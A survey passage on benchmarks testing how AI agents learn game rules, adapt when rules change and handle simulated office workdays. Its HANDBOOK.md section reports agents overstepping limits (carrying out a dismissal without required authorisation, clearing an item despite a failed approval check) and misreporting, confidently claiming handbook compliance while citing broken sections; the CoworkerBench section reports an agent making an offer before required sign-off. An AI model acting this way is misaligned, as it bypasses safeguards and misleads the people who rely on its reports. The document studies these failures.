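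SynergyCorp shows how much it helps to learn a real rule. In the tenth episode, the agents had 30 actions and met bosses they had never seen. Opus 5 had learned to tell bosses' preferences from the things on their desks, and scored the maximum of 137. Claude Sonnet 5 tested each boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67. Across all ten games of this type, Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when Li and colleagues kept the games' contents the same, but by only 2.23 when they changed them. Opus 5's improvement per episode fell less, from 4.10 points to 3.51.

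### A board game that models could not learn

Three months before Learn2Play Bench, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench and reported no learning at all. In this test, models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good play. The agents can read the rulebook and look up any card, but they have to discover which events count among the 21 scored objectives and what sort of play achieves them.

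The player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Dangers cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got about eight.

Epoch told the agents that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count and encouraged them to take notes. Over 10 or 30 playthroughs, their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player achieved. They also tried few kinds of deck, although the earlier playthroughs didn't count and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many kinds as the older Opus 4.1.

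Failing to discover good strategies was only part of the agents' problem. When Epoch gave them all the advice an experienced player could think of, they achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests the models had trouble turning general advice into moves.

### The audit and the overpowered card

According to Epoch AI's documentation page for the test, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch then paid 15 people in July and August to play the same version through a text interface, with up to ten playthroughs each. Two dropped out. The highest human score is now all 21 objectives.

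Epoch also hired Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, to examine the test. The auditors praised the game but doubted that the set-up gave models a fair chance to learn. An agent could carry lessons forward only through its notes and through compaction, which replaces an overlong transcript with a summary. The auditors found that the agents' notes were full of anecdotes and contained unresolved contradictions. They suggested turning off notes and compaction to see what difference each made.

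Epoch considered this impractical, because a single playthrough fills the transcript several times. It instead compares agents that have had practice with agents that have not:

$$\text{learning score} = \text{best of 2 playthroughs after 8 for practice} - \text{best of 2 without practice}$$

An agent that achieves 9 objectives after practice and 6 without has a learning score of 3. Testing the agent with and without practice avoids a weakness of comparing early and late episodes in a single run. An agent that knows its early episodes don't count may spend them on experiments, which lowers its early scores and exaggerates its improvement. Epoch's figures for people still have this weakness, because a player who has completed eight playthroughs can't then be tested without practice.

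Epoch rejected most of the auditors' other suggestions, such as making agents reorganise their notes regularly or warning them before compaction. It regards coping with these problems as part of the ability it wants to measure, but accepts that a more helpful harness might produce more learning. Changing the transcript length that triggers compaction was enough alone to shift GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives.

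At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts, according to a summary on *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page listing that researcher's reports. It exploited one overpowered card that let it skip much of the work of travelling and managing fatigue. The best human player had found the same trick, but earlier models had played the card without discovering what it could do.

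Epoch banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure all-round skill instead of whether a model could find "one weird trick". The ban makes sense for that purpose, but finding a card's hidden power is also a discovery about how the world works. The perfect scores alone don't show whether Astra discovered the card's power through practice or just by reading the card list. Only a comparison with unpractised runs could show that.

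By October, such comparisons did show learning. In one setting, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives and other leading models two to three more. Epoch has also seen more capable models take better notes. The lack of improvement in July 2026 therefore reflected the models available then, and it lasted about three months.

### ARC-AGI-3: the same problem on a grid

ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based games on a coloured grid instead of text. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and confirmed that people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. An agent's score depends on how many levels it solves and how efficiently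 it solves them.

The first scores were tiny. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Results* shows what followed in 2026:

| Date | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 10.05% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.81% |
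| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The rise from 7.78% to 99.95% in eight weeks overstates how much the models changed, because the harness changed as well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published between the two results, attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Noqta, a technology site, explains that the model had access to the record of moving a purple block but not to the hypothesis behind the move. The harness also deleted the start of any transcript longer than about 175,000 characters, including the agent's first discoveries.

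When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless compares the new model's score with the improved settings (99.9%) to GPT-5.6 Sol's score without them (7.8%), and mentions the difference in settings in a footnote.

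ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results on both kinds of harness. On the standard one, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra's best score was 62.7%, still far above any score from July. Reasoning more or less before each move changed Astra's score a lot on this harness, but hardly at all on the one that kept its reasoning. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% on the other, presumably because a model that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again at every turn.

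The gap between harnesses persists in the newest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on a harness that keeps its reasoning and 70.3% on the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%.

### How Astra worked out the rules

Astra kept unusually compact notes, inventing a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs instead. For a maze game with guards, it began with a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the grid. Astra built these tools itself, whereas the dungeon agents that James tested kept a list of hypotheses because their harness required it.

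With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions even after models began to solve the games, because it thought the models would have to explore more. Astra's best run, however, cost nearly $19,000 in fees, while the human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

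A much smaller system that keeps good records can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a compressed open model and run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests its hypotheses with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. It scored 75.56% on a public leaderboard in a contest run by ARC Prize. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, including some extra training of the model, so the files alone don't explain it.

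### Why the scores rose so fast

ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands how one of these games works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. A model that almost understands the game may make no progress. A moderate improvement in forming and testing hypotheses can therefore turn many failures into near-perfect results at once, and a model that scored 8% may have been close to having a useful ability.

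The low scores also partly measured forgetting. The same may be true of some models that still score below 10%, although many of these are small or cheap and may be worse at working out rules. Frieder's result suggests that a low score in a plain harness is poor evidence of what a model could do in a better one.

Training may have contributed too. A company can produce any number of small grid games and let a model practise on them. ARC Prize scores models on games it doesn't publish, which prevents them from memorising solutions but not from practising similar games. Epoch suspected in July that focused training would improve play in *Earthborne Rangers* and that companies hadn't made it a priority. What OpenAI has published about Astra's score doesn't settle how much such practice mattered.

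The improvement extends beyond one kind of game, since learning scores in *Earthborne Rangers* rose in the same months. But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are short, with fixed goals and actions that always have the same effect, so a perfect score there doesn't mean that a model can learn any unfamiliar world. In October, Astra averaged 56.1 across the games of Learn2Play Bench, and its best scores averaged 76.2. The two benchmarks use different scales, and Li and colleagues did not run Astra in Codex, where GPT-5.6 Sol had gained 17 points. Even so, Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 but missed about a quarter of the available points on Learn2Play Bench, even counting only its best scores.

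## Changing rules: noticing and adapting when the world is altered

In ARC-AGI-3 and Learn2Play Bench, a rule stays true once the agent has found it. In a world whose rules change, what the agent has learned becomes misleading. An agent that has opened the cellar door ten times with a brass key has good reason to try the brass key again, even when only a silver key now works. To adapt, it has to notice that something is wrong, work out what has changed and revise its plan, all while pursuing the coin.

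### What counts as a changed rule

A rule change alters $T$, the world's transition rules. Several other changes can look much the same to an agent standing at a door that won't open:

| Change in the three-room world | What has changed |
| --- | --- |
| A silver key now opens the cellar door, and the brass key doesn't | The rule |
| The brass key is beside the well instead of in the tin | The layout |
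| The agent must fetch the tin instead of the coin | The goal |
| A note corrects an earlier message about where the key is | The agent's evidence |

Menon and colleagues changed the goal by reversing the instructions in their simulated investment firm. Li and colleagues changed only the layout, by reshuffling characters and objects between episodes. A new task that arrives during a simulated workday adds a goal, whereas Epoch AI changed the rules by banning an overpowered card.

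A designer can announce a rule change or make it silently, either between episodes or during one. An announced change tests whether the agent follows the new rule, while a silent one also tests whether it notices the change. In some worlds, the agent can also change the rules.

In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) sort changes by how they affect the length of the shortest solution. A barrier makes it longer, as when a door that needed one key now needs two. A shortcut makes it shorter, as when the door no longer needs a key. A delta leaves the length the same, as when the door needs a different key. Shortcuts are easy to miss because the old plan still works. The small OpenAI model that Arghal and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when it kept fetching a key after they had removed the door.

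Whether a change matters also depends on the agent. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *NovelGym* that a lamp's height is irrelevant to a robot vacuum cleaner. Both this team and Balloch's built their grid worlds mainly for planning programs and programs that learn by trial and error, so their definitions are more useful here than their results.

### A door whose key changes at step 50

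In NovGrid's main example, a yellow key opens a door until, at some point, only a blue key will. A variant of the three-room world shows how to measure an agent's response to such a change. A brass key and a silver key hang in the kitchen, and the brass one opens the cellar. Fetching a coin takes five commands: take the key, unlock the door, go north, take the coin, go south. Whenever the agent returns, the door locks, the keys go back on their hooks and a new coin appears. After step 50 of a 100-step run, only the silver key works. The only sign of the change is the message "The key will not turn."

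Three agents play. The quick one and the stubborn one have both learned that the brass key works. After the change, the quick one tries the brass key once before switching, and the stubborn one tries it 15 times. The guesser never learned which key works. It picks one at random every time and tries the other if the first fails, so it needs five or seven commands to get a coin.

| Agent | Coins, steps 1–50 | Coins, steps 51–100 | Steps to detection | Steps to recovery | Score lost |
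| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 10 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Stubborn | 10 | 7 | 17 | 20 | 3 |
| Guesser | about 8 | about 8 | – | – | about 0 |

Steps to detection are counted from the change to the first command that departs from the old rule, and steps to recovery are counted from the change to the next coin. The score lost is the first-half score minus the second-half score.

The guesser has the smallest drop after the rules change, so it adapts best by that measure, although it collects the fewest coins overall. It had no knowledge that the change could make outdated. A small drop therefore shows adaptability only in an agent that was doing well before the change.

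An agent is sometimes right to retry an action that has failed. If a lock jams at random one time in five, a single failure is weak evidence that the rules have changed, but three in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Rules that the player rewrites

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the player changes the rules and so doesn't need to detect the changes. Words lie on the grid as blocks, and three blocks in a row form a rule, such as "wall is stop". Pushing one of these blocks out of line cancels the rule and lets the player walk through walls.

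*Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simplified version of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. In one level there is no way to win at first, so the player has to break the rule "wall is stop", form "door is win" and walk to the door. In a harder level, a wall shuts in the player's character, Baba, and the word blocks that make the wall solid are in a corner where the player can't move them. The player has to break "baba is you" and form "key is you" to control a key on the other side of the wall instead.

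Cloos and colleagues showed three 2024 models a picture of each level, with ten solved examples, and asked for a plan. GPT-4o was perfect on four of five simple tests that required no rule changes. On a set of levels like the harder one above, the three models got 15% to 20% right. *BALROG* later put the game into text, with 40 levels. A sample in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) lists the active rules, then the position of every block relative to the player. In June 2025, *Baba is LLM* (2025) still described reasoning about changing rules as a challenge for reasoning models.

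Leading models have since become good at it. Quesma, a company that makes tests for AI agents, runs Baba Is Bench, in which agents play levels of the game through a text interface. Migdał reports the August 2026 results in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Each model made three attempts at the eight introductory levels, and those that solved at least seven made one attempt at each of the 15 levels in the next stage, the Lake.

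| Model | Introductory attempts solved | Lake levels solved | Cost of the Lake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 14 | $31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 14 | $53 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 14 | $56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 14 | $62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 13 | $102 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 75% | 13 | $8 |

No model solved the last Lake level, Sunken Temple. Migdał found no sign that the models already knew the solutions, although the game is popular. One weak model, Qwen3.8 27B, tried to solve levels in one go without exploring the board and succeeded in 21% of its introductory attempts.

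These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the models used different harnesses. The results show that good models can plan several rule changes ahead. But the rules in force are always visible on the grid, so the game cannot test whether a model would notice a change someone else made.

### A different handbook for every task

In an office, someone else usually sets the rules in a long document, and *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents obey such documents. Experts wrote ten handbooks for fictional companies in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. For each of 65 tasks, the researchers then altered the rules and thresholds that decide the outcome, such as who may approve a dismissal or how long a lab result remains valid. Having seen another version therefore doesn't help an agent and may mislead it. The altered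 handbooks are 20 to 124 pages long.

The requests are short. In one, a colleague asks the agent to schedule exit interviews for all departing employees who need one. The agent has to combine a 41-page handbook, an e-mail in which its author amends the procedure, tickets about the departures, the employees' replies about when they are free, and a calendar that already has 283 events.

The 65 tasks have 824 automatic checks in total, which inspect files, mailboxes, calendars and other records after each run. Of these, 592 test for required results and 232 for prohibited ones. Three of the interview task's eight checks test for the right meetings at the right times, and the other five confirm that the agent changed nothing else, for example that the calendar contains exactly 286 events. A run fails if any of its checks fails.

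When the test came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 21.9% of runs. In July, Claude Fable 5 reached 36.2%. Surge AI, the company behind the test, has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 52.3%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 47.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 47.1%. Many failed runs miss only one check, and allowing one failed check would raise Opus 4.8's score to about 46%. But the missed check is often an important safeguard, such as an approval.

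Panavas and colleagues read failed runs and found that most fitted one of four patterns. In one pattern, agents let a request override the handbook. For example, one task allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a different person, a vice president, orders one by e-mail. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one run, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway.

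Other agents made a required check and then ignored the result. In one case, a finance handbook required a manager to approve any unresolved item over $5,000, but a junior analyst had approved his own item of $7,500. Opus 4.8 looked up who he was, concluded despite the result that he was the company's financial controller, and cleared the item.

Agents also skipped checks, assuming they would pass. One handbook forbids sending lab results to an insurer if they are more than six months old. Without opening the lab file, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent a request based on results that were one day too old, even though the date was in the file's name.

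In the fourth pattern, which accompanied nearly all the others, the agent finished by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

None of these patterns involves an agent following an older version of a rule. Each agent receives one main handbook and usually finds the relevant passage, so the alterations serve mostly to prevent memorised answers. The low scores are good evidence that mid-2026 models often failed to follow written rules under pressure from other messages, but weak evidence about how well they adapt to change. A direct test would give the same agent the same task under the original and altered handbooks and compare the results.

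### Worlds that contradict what a model expects

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, make that kind of comparison on command-line tasks, without telling the agent about the changes. Their program, AGNI, looks for assumptions that a successful run relied on, such as the agent being able to save files in a certain folder. It then makes one assumption false, for example by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions or grading. It keeps the altered task only if the old solution now fails and an adapted one works. The agent starts afresh each time, so the expectation the change violates comes from its training, not from an earlier episode.

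Let $P_{\text{base}}$ be the share of runs an agent passes in the original world, $P_{\text{novel}}$ the share in the altered world, and $P_{\text{disc}}$ the share in the altered world when the instructions disclose the change. Singh and colleagues define

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

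An agent that passes 90% of the original tasks and 60% of the altered ones has an adaptation gap of 30 points. If it passes 81% of the altered tasks when told about the change, it recovers 21 of those points, so its recovery fraction is 0.7.

On the largest of three task sets, seven models averaged 84.1% in the original worlds and 53.4% in the altered ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, well below two models that had started lower. Telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, so some of the difficulty remained even when they knew.

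These results also show the guesser's advantage, since the model that passed fewer of the original tasks had the smaller gap. On the hardest task set, the gap was 14.7 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 29.3 for GPT-5.4-mini. But GPT-OSS-120B had passed only 28.0% of the original tasks, so it lost more than half of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost about two-fifths.

The main difficulty was often adapting to the change rather than noticing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok 4.20 in only 47.1%. Models that adapted badly tended to retry what had just failed. The exact figures call for some caution because GPT-5.5 also judged whether models had recognised the change and revised their strategy, including in its own runs.

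Training can reduce the problem. Ordinary practice on command-line tasks raised the score of the small model Qwen3-8B from 36.3% to 56.9% in original worlds, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% in altered ones. When Singh and colleagues replaced half the practice tasks with altered versions of the other half, the model's score in altered worlds rose to 29.5%. Making the model state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, raised that score to 37.9%.

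Expectations are harder to give up when they concern the laws of nature. In *SciGame* (2026), agents try to discover scientific laws, some real and some altered. Given four observations per task, nine models found an average of 58.6% of the real laws in the historical tasks, but none of the altered ones. On a second set of altered laws, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 9.7% to 16.7% when it could choose its own experiments. The paper suggests that knowledge of familiar laws interferes with finding altered ones. But four observations may also be too few to identify an unfamiliar law, in which case even a model with no preconceptions would often fail.

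### Silent changes in the middle of a run

Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to study how people respond when a rule changes without warning. The player matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. After several correct matches in a row, the matching rule changes.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, give this test to language models in text and in pictures. A player completes a rule with $c = 5$ correct matches in a row. If rule $i$ takes $g_i$ guesses and the player completes $n_c$ of $N$ rules, the score is

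$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\frac{c}{g_i}$$

A player who needed eight guesses for every rule would score 5/8, or 0.625. Eleven people averaged 0.782, and 0.838 when they could see the record of their earlier moves, as the models can. A player who keeps to the old rule until it fails gets at least one match wrong after each change, unless a card fits both rules. With six rules, such a player can normally score at most about 0.86. A higher score suggests that the player expected the change, which is possible for a model trained on descriptions of this well-known test.

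Models quickly got better at adapting to changed rules. In April 2025, *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every tested model performed well below people and got no more accurate the longer a rule stayed in force. A month later, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reported the opposite for models that can process images. By March 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues found that the best of ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched or exceeded people on the text version. Weaker models working from pictures made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they stopped following it or went back to one that the feedback had already ruled out.

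Card sorting is easy because it has only three or four possible rules. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set. The agent handles cases in areas such as healthcare or cybersecurity and chooses one of four increasingly strong responses to each. A hidden rule uses some of the numbers in the case to determine the best response. Between batches of cases, the agent can invent test cases and see how well each response would do. Partway through, the program changes the rule without telling the agent, replacing one of the numbers that matter with another and reversing the effect of a third.

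In the results for five of the eight models, an accuracy of 0 means the model did no better than random choice, and 100 means it always chose the best response. The last column scores, also out of 100, how well the model identified what had changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Different test cases tried | Identifying the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 88 | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | 47.6 |
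| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 113 | 44.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | 6.3 |

The six models that had learned something before the change lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after it. By the end, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. The weakest models showed no significant drop because their scores had been near chance from the start.

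When Wang and colleagues forced agents to test more cases, the average number tested rose from 34 to 54, but accuracy fell by two points, probably because the agents chose uninformative cases. In over a third of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the agents described the rule the same way before and after it changed. They were also better at noticing when a different number began to matter than when the effect of a familiar one was reversed.

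Part of the difficulty comes from the harness. By default, it deletes completed cases and the agent's choices from the transcript and leaves only the rewards, so the agent cannot look back to see which decisions began to fail. Keeping the cases in the transcript raised average accuracy by 9.4 points. Removing the rule change raised accuracy by 6.2 points on average but made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol. The rule change therefore probably did not cause a lasting drop in that model's accuracy, unless the model explored less when its scores stayed high.

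There is little evidence on the strongest current models. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and the strongest model in the command-line study was GPT-5.5. Astra's results with altered scientific laws involve expectations it formed in training, so they don't show how well it would notice a change to a rule it had just learned. Some tests also change too much at once to isolate this skill. For example, the grid puzzle in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) combines changing dynamics with spreading hazards and noisy observations.

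Sometimes the rules stay the same and only the evidence changes. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the game openly corrects one earlier observation. A good player should revise the conclusions that depended on it and keep the rest. *ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 12 workplace scenarios with 337 rounds of questions and 45 updates. For example, a direct message might report a four-minute outage while a monitoring log records 47 minutes, and a later audit might reveal that the repair was incomplete.

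The strongest model in the main comparison, GPT-5.5, averaged 78.3% on these rounds in April 2026. Agents handled new evidence well when it added to what they knew, and failed most often when it required them to reinterpret something they had already accepted. Errors did not simply increase with the number of updates.

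## Office worlds: meeting obligations among simulated colleagues

In *ClawArena*, the agent reads workplace messages and answers questions about them. In an office world, the agent is an employee with an e-mail account, a role and colleagues. It has to find out what it must do for whom, and do it before the day ends.

Suppose the three-room world were an office, with a locked archive in place of the cellar and a client's contract in place of the coin. At 9:15 the client writes that she has a call about the contract at three o'clock and doesn't have a copy. Only Ana in facilities can open the archive, and she reads her e-mail after lunch. Under the handbook, staff may not send out a contract without written consent from the legal team. Two invoices also have to go out by noon.

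The agent has to infer from the client's message that it should fetch the contract, since nobody has told it to. It has to write to Ana and the legal team straight away, because both will take time, and send the invoices while it waits. In the original three-room world, the agent had one stated goal, everything it needed within reach, and no deadline. Here it must divide its time among several goals, depend on other people for what it needs, and meet fixed deadlines. How it reaches a goal also matters, so it fails if it gets the contract to the client by three without the legal team's consent.

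Having many duties at once is itself hard for agents. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes a test from early 2026 in which three agent systems worked on 12 to 46 office tasks at once. The share they completed fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the load grew. At those rates, an agent finishes about two tasks out of 12 and four out of 46, so it completes more tasks under the heavier load but also leaves far more undone.

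### From TheAgentCompany to a running workday

An early office world, *TheAgentCompany* (2024), put agents in a small simulated software company, where they browsed internal websites, wrote code, ran programs and messaged their co-workers. Language models played these co-workers. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the company used working copies of Plane for managing projects, GitLab for code, RocketChat for messages and ownCloud for files. Each task had several checkpoints, and agents received partial credit for reaching some of them. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks.

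*WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that every task in TheAgentCompany creates or resets its own environment, so the tasks share no company history. *MiniCorp* (2026) finds that most tests of office work similarly offer realistic surroundings but stop at the end of one task, while tests that run a business for months tend to have a single operator in a very simple world. Several office worlds from late 2026 simulate one working day, which is long enough for duties to pile up and interfere with each other.

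### Colleagues, clocks and checks

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) describes such a day in detail. Its 100 tasks cover 60 occupations and include 482 simulated co-workers. The agent starts with a name, a position and a folder of the sort of material a new employee would get, such as the firm's handbook. Its work is either already in the inbox or arrives during the day.

The agent uses tools to read and change the contents of mock mail, chat, calendar and file-sharing programs. Other office worlds add business databases. *AutoBuddy* (2026), for example, has simulated systems for customer support, sales and finance.

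In CoworkerBench, the simulated clock advances only when the agent calls the model. Each call advances it by 30 seconds, however long the model really takes, so the agent can make 120 calls per simulated hour. If an agent misses a deadline, it's because it did things in the wrong order or misjudged what was urgent, not because the server was slow.

Language models play the colleagues, but ordinary code decides when they act. A colleague gets a turn only when a message or change from the agent reaches it, or when the task's script calls for one, for instance at a set time. Colleagues can't trigger each other's turns, which prevents the simulated day from turning into a conversation among them. If a scripted event doesn't happen as written, Barres et al. discard the run.

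After the day ends, a grader compares its records with a list of checks. Code can work out many of the right answers in advance. In an example from *AutoBuddy*, a research lab finishes three experiments, then rules that staff may compare only experiments that used the same training data. The code has a record of which data each experiment used, so it can calculate what a correct report must contain. The agent sees the evidence and its colleagues' request but has to work out the answer itself.

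It is hard to write code that recognises whether an e-mail contains a promise, so CoworkerBench uses a language model to judge its checks. The model must quote the records to support each verdict. Of the 566 checks, 28.6% require the agent *not* to do something.

### One workday, played three times

In one CoworkerBench task, the agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast has pushed an advertiser's show off the schedule. The agent has to update the listings, send the new schedule to the department that handles advertising slots, and inform the control room and the newsroom. It also has to deal with the advertiser. Her contract, which is in the agent's files, requires the sales manager to agree in writing to any replacement slot before the station proposes it to her.

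GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, did this workday three times and passed all 12 checks once. In the other two runs, it offered the advertiser a slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of them, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it. The agent did the rest of the work in that run correctly, so a check of the finished schedule alone would have found nothing wrong.

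Other models also missed the problem. Barres and colleagues asked five models to judge runs without showing them the checks. The models read the two failed workdays 30 times in total and approved of the agent's conduct every time. Claude Fable 5.2 noticed the early offer but reasoned that the slot was the director's to schedule. The agent's mistake probably wasn't a momentary lapse, since other models also misjudged whose decision it was.

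The same weakness shows up across the whole test. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet alone with what they had, but only 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. They averaged 61.3% on checks about keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly. Longer reasoning cut the agents' failures to do something required by 30%, but their failures to hold back by only 10%.

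The best agent, again Astra, solved 68.2% of the tasks in a single run. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four strong models had failed, so this score is a poor measure of performance on office work in general.

### ORGWorld: a whole day without a mistake

A CoworkerBench task has about five colleagues on average. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) introduced 56 workdays on 2 December, each with 15 colleagues and nine business systems. Each workday lasts nine hours and takes place in a different simulated company. The company handbook consists of 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

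The agent handles routine requests by following the procedures in the handbook, and it coordinates a project that involves several departments. Only colleagues can complete the project's subtasks, so being good at doing tasks itself doesn't help the agent with them. It has to ask the right person, wait for the result and pass it on to whoever needs it next. New events arrive throughout the day, so it also has to keep deciding which duty comes first.

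Programs use the records to check whether the business outcomes are right, whether the agent did anything prohibited, and whether it met the time limits. The agent solves a workday only if it fulfils every required duty and takes no prohibited action. A single impossible duty would make a day impossible to solve, so experts reviewed the days and the designers checked that each one was solvable.

Of the 18 models tested, Claude Fable 5.2 did best, solving 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%). Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen models solved 11 or fewer (less than 20%).

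With only 56 days, luck could easily shift a score near 70% by 12 points in either direction, so the order of the top two models is less certain than it looks. But the gap between Fable 5.2 and the 13 weakest models is far too large to be due to luck.

The score counts only the days on which a model fulfils all its duties. A model that misses one duty every day scores 0%, as does a model that never opens its inbox, so a low score doesn't mean that a model did little of the work. HANDBOOK.md had the same kind of rule, and many failed runs there missed only one check. The score measures how often nobody would have had to fix anything afterwards, which is what matters to an employer who wants to leave the agent unsupervised. Fable 5.2 met this standard on about seven days in ten.

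### SWE-CoWork: building software from scattered requirements

Colleagues in ORGWorld do parts of the work, while those in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) hold the information the agent needs to do the work itself. The test has 101 programming assignments, each in a different real software project, and a simulated engineering organisation of 26 colleagues, each of whom has particular responsibilities and knows only some of the facts.

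In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), an agent starts with a briefing of about 200 words. It can consult a project board, several versions of the project's documents, old chats and earlier code changes, but these sources don't always agree. The decisive requirements are spread over six colleagues on average. The agent has eight hours to question them, settle the contradictions, write and test the code, and write a handover note. The reference solutions add almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average.

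The agent never sees the tests used to score it. The main measure covers tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the new feature works. An agent completes an assignment only if it passes all the tests.

| Model | Target tests passed | Assignments completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

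None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly ever wrote to colleagues and obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

### Why complete requirements didn't help agents finish

To test whether the agents failed because they didn't find out what to build, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start. Both models passed about 16 percentage points more of the target tests, with Astra reaching nearly 79%, but neither completed any additional assignments.

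The formula for compounding error shows roughly how odd this is. If Astra got each part of an assignment right 63% of the time, independently of the others, its 8% rate of complete success would correspond to about 5.5 parts per assignment. Getting each part right 79% of the time should then have raised complete success to about 27%, or around 28 assignments instead of 8.

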